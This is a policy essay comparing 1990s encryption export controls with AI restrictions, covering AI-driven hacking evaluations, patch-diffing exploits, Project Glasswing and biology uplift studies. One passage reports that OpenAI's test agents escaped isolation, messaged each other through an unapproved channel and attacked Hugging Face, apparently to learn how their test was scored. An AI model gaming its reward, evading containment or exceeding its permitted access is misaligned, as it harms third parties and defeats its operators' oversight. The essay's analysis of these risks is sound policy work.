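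The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had used for its own hacking until someone leaked the agency's tool. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms the fix had not spread far enough, because many organizations had not installed it.

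Encryption can be used to attack as well as defend, as ransomware shows. The cipher protects whoever holds the key, which here is the criminal. But the attacker has to break in first, usually through a stolen password or a software flaw, and encryption elsewhere in the system helps prevent some break-ins. Victims with good backups can restore their files without paying. Many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it, which works without locking any files.

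The export controls of the 1990s would not have prevented ransomware either. Criminals needed only a small amount of public-key code, which was already in books and programs around the world, and they would not have given the government a copy of their private keys. Ransomware is a real harm of widespread cryptography, but a weak argument for those controls. Encryption still protects far more people than it harms in this way, since nearly everyone who uses the Internet depends on it.

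### Why nobody can measure the lost intelligence

The spread of encryption may have done the most harm to national security surveillance, for which there is the least public evidence. The courts' wiretap reports leave out the NSA's interceptions abroad and those under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that covers spying on foreign agents inside the United States. Denning and Baugh left national security cases out of their survey because the information was classified, although they said policymakers had to take it into account.

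Even full access to an agency's files would not settle the question. The agency may know that it failed to read a message, but not whether the message was harmless or contained a plan for an attack. It also has reasons to hide its failures, because disclosing them would show targets which products are safe, and its successes, because targets would then switch products.

The little public evidence is mixed. In 1994, an expert panel commissioned by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, judged that communications intelligence was "better than ever", as Foley recounts. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had put great effort into weakening or getting around encryption. This suggests that encryption was a real obstacle but that the agency could sometimes overcome it.

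In 1997, Denning and Baugh recommended that the government record whether investigators broke the encryption, how they did it, what it cost, and whether the case succeeded anyway. The annual wiretap reports now include only the first of these. The record therefore supports only a limited conclusion. The devastation that Freeh predicted did not follow in the years after 2000, but investigators have lost access to many messages since companies made encryption automatic. The effect on intelligence is unknown.

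Encryption tends to favor defenders, but that is a poor guide to who gains from the spread of AI research knowledge, published weights and hosted models, because having an AI model does not by itself protect anyone as a cipher does. It is an even worse guide for chips, which can help attackers or defenders depending on what people run on them.

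## Who gains from the spread of AI?

Encryption mostly helped people protect themselves, but an AI model can help both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends on the field. In computer security both sides gain, and the outcome depends largely on how quickly people install fixes. In biology, new defenses take so long to reach people that attackers may gain more. AI agents can also do damage that nobody intended, a kind of harm that encryption never posed.

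### Why a software flaw is useful to both sides

A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's maker write a patch to fix it, or help an intruder write an exploit to break in through it. Specialists call a flaw the maker does not yet know about a zero-day. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), a suspected Chinese espionage group used one in VMware's vCenter, a program for managing servers, for more than two months before the maker released a patch.

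Publishing the patch creates a second danger. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one, and the lines that changed usually point to the flaw. Attackers can then target every machine whose owner has not installed the update. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, said that a patch "only protects you once you've installed it". AI is better suited to comparing versions than to searching for zero-days, because a model has to read only the two versions and the maker's notes instead of a whole program.

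Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a patch into a working exploit, and AI cuts that to one day. The table shows how long three organizations would be exposed. The patching times for the two slower ones are based on remarks by Jennifer Roberts, an official at an American health research agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that she said health-care organizations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, while other sectors take 60 to 90.

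| Time taken to install the patch | Days exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 75 days | 45 | 74 |
| 491 days (health care) | 461 | 490 |

A typical hospital is exposed for more than a year either way. The change matters most to the careful organization in the first row, which used to finish before the attackers did. It would now have to install every important patch within a day to be as safe as before.

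### What attackers can do with AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can carry out a cyberattack without human help. One test simulates a 32-step break-in to a company's network, from scouting to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16.

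A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, involving industrial systems, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

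Real networks are harder to attack than these test networks. AISI gave the models network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates how long an expert would need to do the hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but it is hard to tell by how much because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of them. Open-weight models trail the best hosted models by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, so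 attackers who cannot use the hosted models do not have to wait long for similar capabilities.

Criminals and spies have begun to use AI in real cyberattacks. As of September 2026, Google had not seen a fully autonomous one, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. In November, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that continuously compared versions of popular software before and after patches, worked out what each patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google found the system, along with data stolen from victims, on a server that the operator had left open to the Internet.

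Some of the attackers' tools were first built to help defenders. Companies hire specialists to break into their networks and show them what to repair, and programmers have built free AI programs to automate this work. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of these programs, ARTEX, since at least August against organizations in finance, health care, energy and government.

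Google found that these tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. They also produce many exploits that do not work. Hundreds of these faulty exploits appeared online after the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, and defenders still had to spend time checking each one.

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may be responsible for much of that rise, but the count alone is not enough to establish this, because more people were also looking for such attacks.

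### What defenders have done with AI

In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year contest for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

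The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The contest did not test the slower work of persuading maintainers to accept a patch and users to install it.

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could repair important software before attackers had models as good. A month later, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

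Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. By contrast, companies using a publicly available Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code over three weeks that spring. They did not have to explain each flaw to an outsider and wait for a reply.

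Anthropic noted in May that most maintainers were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before its finder publishes it, and expected many more patches soon. Few fixes have been recorded since. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has been checking Anthropic's published list of findings. According to its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by 2 November but marked only 217 as fixed. Since early September, it had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

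The true number of fixes is probably higher. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number that Anthropic marked as fixed. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September one of Anthropic's web pages listed 421 patched flaws while another listed 202. Even the highest of these figures is a small fraction of the findings.

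Many of the flaws also turned out to be less serious than the model had estimated. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3 percent those ratings. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged the rest. Bruce Schneier, whose cryptography book Karn had asked to export, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that Anthropic has not released enough detail for anyone to check its claims.

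Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers ignore most flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026 were on the US government's list of exploited flaws. Patches may also have arrived in time to stop attackers from exploiting some of Anthropic's findings.

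Companies with large engineering teams have done better. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with around 1,200 in all of 2025. AI probably accounts for much of that increase. The main limit on how much software defenders could repair used to be finding flaws, but it is now the number of people available to check reports and write patches. This favors large companies over volunteers, though those companies also rely on the volunteers' work.

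### The long run and the transition

There is a good argument that defenders will eventually benefit more than attackers. A software company can search a program for flaws before releasing it, so attackers never see the ones it removes. Defenders also gain when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and there are signs of such overlap. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for managing remote computers securely, say outsiders have several times independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of its own findings as duplicates by November, up from two in September.

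Mozilla draws the most optimistic conclusion, arguing that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. AI would have to catch nearly every serious flaw, including those in new code, for that to happen.

During the transition, however, the same overlap can help attackers. If a defender's model can find a flaw, an attacker's model probably can too, and thousands of flaws were waiting for a patch in November 2026. Once written, a patch still has to reach machines whose owners may have forgotten them, and some connected devices stay in use for 20 years. In November, SonicWall told customers to immediately replace one generation of its firewalls, which guard the edge of a network.

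Installing patches faster also carries risks, because a faulty patch can stop a business from working. Administrators therefore test updates first, which takes longer when there are more of them. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install patches written by AI before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Those customers have to decide whether installing a patch early is more dangerous than leaving the flaw unfixed during the review. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH in November, the American government gave federal agencies three days to patch it.

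Both arguments could be right, since they concern different periods. The evidence from 2026 fits the second one better. Attackers have automated turning patches into exploits, and there is no comparable evidence that ordinary organizations install patches much faster than before. But no one has published a figure for how much additional damage attackers have done with AI, so the size of their advantage is unknown.

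The transition may also be long, because each better model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, which would give whoever gets it first a new advantage. The order in which people get access therefore matters more than it did for encryption.

### Biology

An update can fix a software flaw on millions of machines overnight, but nobody can change the human immune system that quickly. When a new disease appears, researchers have to develop a vaccine or drug and test it on volunteers, manufacturers have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Covid-19 vaccines were among the fastest ever developed, but regulators first authorized a fully tested one about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and people in many countries waited much longer. AI might shorten the design work considerably, but it can do less to speed up trials, manufacturing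 and delivery.

Attackers also face physical obstacles. Working with a virus takes laboratory skills that people normally learn from a teacher, so how much AI adds to the danger depends partly on whether it can replace that teacher.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to attempt five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly gave 76 participants access to the Internet without AI, and 77 access to both the Internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between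 June and August 2025, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is thus compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI making success more than two and a half times as likely.

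The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Its members also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often recommended the wrong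 materials, and novices would have had difficulty noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

AISI's own research is more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as the Internet alone did. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain part of the difference from the trial. But AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Frontier models have far surpassed people with biology doctorates on written questions, though AISI cautions that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful as an expert in the laboratory.

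The trial may also be a poor guide to newer models. Most of the models it used came out before July 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its finding also concerns people with money and equipment, whereas Hong and colleagues studied novices, so the two findings do not contradict each other. As of October 2026, nobody had published a similar randomized trial with that year's models.

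The case for caution in biology therefore rests more on the harm that could follow from underestimating the risk than on proof that AI already makes novices dangerous. One successful attack could harm people worldwide, and they would have to wait months or years for a specific defense.

### Harm that nobody intended

A cipher transforms the data someone gives it and then stops. It may be badly designed, and criminals may use it, but it cannot break into a computer by itself. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions, such as running programs and sending messages, to reach a goal. The operator sets the goal, but the agent chooses most of the steps and may choose some the operator would have forbidden.

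In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Otto writes that the attack did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

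OpenAI did not want this attack and gained nothing from it. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model trained this way may find a method of scoring higher that nobody thought to rule out. The offense-defense balance does not help much in analyzing such a case, because no person decided to attack.

Encryption has no counterpart to this harm, but other software does. In 1988, a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines. The worm followed fixed instructions, so specialists could study one copy and predict what the others would do. OpenAI's agents, however, could devise new steps and share them with one another.

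The attack also shows a limit of rules about who may have a technology. A leading American company was running the models and still controlled them, so no license requirement or ban on publishing weights would have prevented the attack. Better isolation or closer monitoring might have. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

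The spread of capable models still matters because it increases the number of operators who have to isolate and monitor their agents well. A provider can shut down a misbehaving hosted model, but nobody can shut down every copy of published weights, and some of the people who download them will take fewer precautions than OpenAI did. Transformer reports that AISI has also seen rapid gains in the skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines. These skills could make a runaway agent harder to stop. AISI's tests measure whether models can copy themselves when asked, not whether they would do it unprompted.

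### Would restrictions disarm defenders first?

Opponents of AI controls argue that AI also supplies defenses, and that controls would take these away from defenders first, because defenders obey the law. The same argument was strong for encryption.

The argument for wide access to AI is strongest in computer security. Thousands of organizations have to find flaws in their own systems before they can repair them. Attackers have several ways around restrictions on access. An automated system that Google discovered used both commercial models and models running on computers its operator controlled. Criminals also break into companies' cloud accounts and resell access to the AI services there. Help Net Security reports that the fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a day.

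But a restriction can apply to some people and not others. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected defenders access. Anthropic explained in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. The dispute over the June 2026 order was partly about whether Anthropic's next models had such safeguards. Selective access gives defenders a head start of a few months, until open-weight models catch up.

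It is difficult to choose which defenders get access first. About 50 large organizations got early access at first, and most hospitals and small businesses did not, although they benefit when a large supplier fixes software they use. A head start also helps only if people install patches during it, and Glasswing's record on open-source software suggests that much of the time was wasted. A short delay that puts defenders first can improve security, but a broad and lasting restriction would probably do more harm than good.

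The objection is weaker in biology. Most people protect themselves from disease with vaccines and medicines that specialists develop, and do not need a powerful model of their own. A company can give vetted researchers full access and refuse dangerous requests from everyone else. Some legitimate scientists would lose time because the company had not vetted them or its filters were too strict, but this would affect far fewer defenders than a similar restriction would in computer security.

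The objection is weakest when the danger is an AI agent acting on its own. Companies may use AI to watch for misbehaving agents, and a rule that took those tools away would be a mistake. But giving more people an unreliable agent does not protect anyone from it. A developer can remove the danger at its source by keeping the agent offline until the developer is able to contain it, and customers lose only the work the agent would have done for them.

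The comparison with encryption partly holds for research knowledge and published weights, mainly in computer security, where defenders can use both to repair software. It fails for hosted models, because their providers can give defenders access first, and for chips, because they do not protect their owners the way a cipher protects its users.

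## What did control achieve, and what did it cost?

American controls failed to keep strong encryption from people determined to get it. They were more effective at delaying its use by everyone else and keeping it out of the default settings of popular products. American companies lost sales, though nobody could measure how many, and weak encryption stayed in use long after the rules ended. AI controls can also gain time, but probably months rather than years.

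### Did the controls fail?

Whether a control has failed depends on what its supporters hoped it would do. Vermeer recalls that President Kennedy expected as many as 25 countries to have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of them, South Africa, gave its weapons up. Vermeer counts this as a clear success, although controls did not stop North Korea. The encryption rules should be judged the same way, by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without them.

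| Aim | Result by the late 1990s | Likely effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent foreign intelligence targets from getting strong encryption | Capable governments and determined individuals had it | Small |
| Delay its wider use | Few businesses abroad used it | Substantial, but mixed with lack of interest |
| Keep it from becoming the default | Popular American programs came with weak encryption | Large |

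The best evidence is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which a committee of experts wrote while the controls were in force. The committee thought both supporters and critics of the controls were partly right. American export rules could not affect the ciphers that major powers designed for themselves. Probably hundreds of thousands of people knew how to download an encryption program from the Internet. The hostile states that American intelligence most wanted to watch were also the least likely to respect American software licenses.

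But the committee also found that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. More than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States, and foreign companies had not filled the gap that the export rules left. These companies sold many stand-alone encryption programs but very few word processors, browsers or other general products with encryption built in. Most businesses wanted built-in encryption from a company they knew.

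Critics of the controls often cited a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which had listed 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The company had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of them. When the committee read the brochures and manuals for some foreign products, it found serious mistakes. One British product accepted a single character as a key, and the manual for another product suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". American products of the same kind were not necessarily better, but the list overstated how much good encryption was on sale.

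The controls had their clearest effect on default settings, even in the United States, where no law limited encryption. Netscape posted only the version of its browser with weak encryption on the Internet, because foreigners could download anything it posted there. Americans could buy a version with stronger encryption, but far more of them chose the convenient download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it, but the committee expected that many never would. The FBI told the committee that, because of the controls, encryption products might well have reached American buyers more slowly and in smaller numbers.

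This also helps explain why prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann over PGP, a program that anyone could already copy. The committee reasoned that two copies abroad did not threaten American intelligence, but 20 million might.

The controls probably account for several years of delay in the 1990s, but not for the whole period in which most messages remained readable. Americans could buy whatever encryption they liked, yet few used it. After most controls ended in 2000, phones and messaging apps took well over a decade to encrypt by default.

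### The estimates of lost sales

The software and computer industries produced several estimates of what the controls cost them.

| Who made or cited the estimate | Amount | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey by a computer security group | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Revenue at risk in 1993 because companies could not sell programs with DES or similar ciphers worldwide |
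| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion | Possible yearly loss on encryption products by 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion | Possible yearly loss on the computer systems sold with them by 2000 |

The highest figure is 375 times the lowest. The figures cover different years and products, and all came from groups that wanted looser rules. The committee could not even estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It settled on a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year and expected that to grow.

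A lost sale is hard to define. A foreign customer who chose a Swiss supplier might have cared about encryption or only about price. Some customers never asked American companies to bid. If a customer rejected a whole computer system because its encryption was weak, an estimate could include the price of the system or only the value of the encryption. Companies were also reluctant to complain openly because the officials they criticized would decide their next license application.

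An American bank wanted to send encryption to its branch in China, but the State Department held up the export over China's human-rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. Another company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had told it that approval would be a formality.

The export rules also harmed security. Intruders copied papers and computer files at a multinational company's support office in China, where the rules had made it difficult to install encryption that would have limited the harm. Websites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, usually removed its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules, although the government had not meant to restrict identity checking.

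The industry's greatest fear was that foreign competitors would take over the market for good. American companies continued to dominate software after 2000, but the government had lifted most of the controls by then, so this does not show that the industry had exaggerated the danger.

### Weak encryption that outlasted the rules

To sell one product everywhere, companies built browsers and web servers that could use either strong encryption or a weak "export-grade" mode. Many servers still accepted the weak mode in 2015, fifteen years after it had stopped being necessary. That March, researchers in France announced an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

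1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption. An attacker on the network changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. If the server still supports that mode, it sends a weak 512-bit RSA key.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key, although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter what the user and the website send each other.

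Breaking a server's key cost around $100, according to Threatpost (2016). The attack worked only if both the server and the browser were vulnerable, but the affected browsers included Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome on Android phones.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the Internet for servers that accepted the weak mode. On 3 March, 36.7 percent of secure web servers whose identity certificates browsers trusted accepted it. About a week later, the share had fallen to 6.5 percent. The Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that most of these sites belonged to content delivery networks, which serve web pages for many customers. A few companies could therefore fix many servers.

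Logjam, announced two months later, used the same trick against the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime number that the two sides share, and many servers used the same one. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) spent a week on calculations for one 512-bit prime. They could then break any exchange that used it in about a minute.

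| Attack | Sites measured | Share at risk when announced |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | Servers with certificates that browsers trusted | 36.7% |
| FREAK | The million most popular domains | 9.6% |
| Logjam | Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 8.4% |
| Logjam | Sites with certificates that browsers trusted | 3.4% |

The Logjam figures come from SecurityWeek. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* gives 7 percent for the most popular sites, rather than 8.4 percent, because it counts only those the researchers could attack with that single prime. About 82 percent of vulnerable servers used that prime, and 82 percent of 8.4 is just under 7.

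Researchers demonstrated both attacks, and no victims are known. Careless programmers and server operators share the blame, since nobody had to keep the weak mode after 2000. But the weak mode existed only because the government had restricted exports of the strong one.

Radio equipment had a similar problem. Police forces, ambulance services and power companies in many countries use a European radio standard called TETRA, whose designers kept its ciphers secret. In July 2023, the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue revealed that one of the ciphers, TEA1, accepted an 80-bit key but reduced it to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can try in about a minute. EFF's 1998 DES machine could test that many DES keys in a twentieth of a second.

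The European standards body ETSI denied this was a back door and said the export rules of the time had determined the cipher's strength. European governments, like the American government, restricted encryption exports. Unlike a website, a radio network can be expensive to replace, so some operators were still using a cipher whose strength officials had limited in the 1990s.

### Covert influence over suppliers

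Governments also weakened encryption without announcing any rule. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever had chosen the generator's two fixed constants might hold a secret that would let them predict its output.

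News reports based on Edward Snowden's documents pointed to the same generator in September 2013. NIST told people to stop using it and later removed it from the standard. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) repeats an allegation that the NSA paid the encryption company RSA $10 million to add a vulnerability to software it sold. RSA has denied knowingly weakening its products.

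Someone else later made use of the generator. In 2015, the network-equipment maker Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of the generator. This change could have let the intruder read customers' private traffic.

The NSA also lost influence over standards. In 2018, the International Organization for Standardization rejected two NSA-designed ciphers, Simon and Speck, after delegates from several countries, including American allies, said they did not trust the agency. No one had publicly shown that either cipher had a back door. The NSA helps protect American systems as well as spying on foreign ones, so its loss of credibility made its good advice less useful.

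The Swiss company Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines to governments around the world, shows how long covert control can last. American intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and sabotaged its products, as the cr.yp.to blog's *The sins of the 90s* (2024) recounts. West Germany's foreign intelligence service was a partner until the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. For decades, the United States could read messages that more than a hundred governments encrypted on the company's machines.

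This worked because customers trusted a company from a neutral country and could not easily test its machines. But the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, so the most important adversaries escaped this form of control too.

Such an arrangement would suit a hosted AI model, because the provider can already read customers' requests and could secretly share them with a government. If a case were proven, it would also be harder to reassure foreign buyers of American chips.

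### Did the end of the controls bring privacy?

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, accepts that the end of the export controls was a victory but argues that it did not give people privacy. In 1997, the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as a way to pay for the Internet and put no limits on how companies tracked their users. Companies quickly adopted encryption to protect card payments but did not make private email standard, although PGP had shown how. The government could then get from companies much of the information it might otherwise have had to intercept.

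Whittaker also makes the bolder claim that online commerce and large corporate databases could not have grown without strong encryption. On this view, the campaign against export controls helped create commercial surveillance.

Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over the controls, rejected this claim on the cr.yp.to blog. Amazon's revenue grew from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in force and 95 percent of secure web connections used 512-bit RSA. Credit agencies and marketing firms had kept computer files on millions of people since the 1960s. Facebook had half a billion users by 2010, when connections to it reportedly weren't encrypted. Bernstein asked how keeping the export rules would have prevented any of this.

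Bernstein's argument about causes is stronger. Weak encryption did not stop people from shopping online in the 1990s, and companies had been helping the government spy long before 1999. For decades, telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA copies of millions of telegrams. He also shows that campaigners had worried about companies as well as governments. The "Cypherpunk's Manifesto" of 1993, for example, warned readers not to expect privacy from either.

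Whittaker's narrower point holds despite his criticism. Removing a restriction on encryption let companies protect their users but did not require them to. Likewise, a government that lifts controls on AI models leaves their developers to decide what safeguards to include and what customer data to keep.

### What a delay is worth

Delay itself helped the NSA, because the agency could read foreigners' messages for as long as they used weak encryption. It also gave the government time to prepare for losing that access. The National Research Council warned that the government might have only "a relatively small window of time" to influence how the world used encryption. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually and helping the police and intelligence agencies adjust.

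Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). A new capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes widely available as costs fall. Toner calls the period between these stages an "adaptation buffer". She doubts that governments can stop the spread without increasingly intrusive control over computing and wants them to use the buffer to prepare.

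In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue for resilience, which means building defenses that work even when attackers have capable AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used to sell a product or steal passwords, so they would put the defenses in email filters and browsers. They also fear that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so a failure at one would affect everyone.

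Their case is strong where the defenses exist and people can install them. It depends partly on their expectation that AI will change society over decades, which would leave time to adapt. It is weaker if capabilities arrive much faster, or if a single attack could kill a great many people before anyone could respond.

Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor all want better defenses, but they do not settle how much time a restriction could add. Suppose attackers will get a capability *d* days after defenders learn of it, and the defenders need *t* days to prepare. If *t* is larger than *d*, the defenders are exposed for *t* − *d* days. Each day that a restriction delays the attackers removes one day of exposure, up to *t* − *d* days. If the defenders start preparing only once attackers have the capability, the delay just postpones the harm.

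The table applies this to delays of six months and three years. Six months is about how far the best hosted models are currently ahead of open-weight ones.

| Task | Time needed | Exposure left after a six-month delay | Exposure left after a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a patch in most industries | 60–90 days | None | None |
| Install a patch in health care | 491 days | About 10 months | None |
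| Replace a national encryption standard, as the United States replaced DES | About 8 years | About 7.5 years | About 5 years |

The last row runs from 1997, when NIST began looking for a successor to DES, to 2005, when it withdrew DES. Six months is enough time to install an existing patch, but not to replace old equipment. Someone also has to write the patch first, and Project Glasswing found flaws in open-source software much faster than volunteers could fix them.

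In biology, researchers cannot make a vaccine against an unknown virus in advance, but they could use a delay to improve disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment or get more companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Six months would be enough to change some rules and buy some supplies, but not to build factories. A delay of several years would be much more valuable, but current policies probably could not provide one.

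People also evade restrictions on who may use a hosted model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout thinks export controls at best delay the spread of capabilities, and that the companies providing access can stop abuse most easily because they see accounts, payments and patterns of use.

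### What AI controls have cost so far

The best figures on costs come from export controls on chips. In April 2025, the American government began requiring licenses to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter. These figures are firmer than the estimates of the 1990s because they concern actual goods and orders. Later losses are harder to attribute because the Chinese government also discouraged companies there from buying Nvidia's chips.

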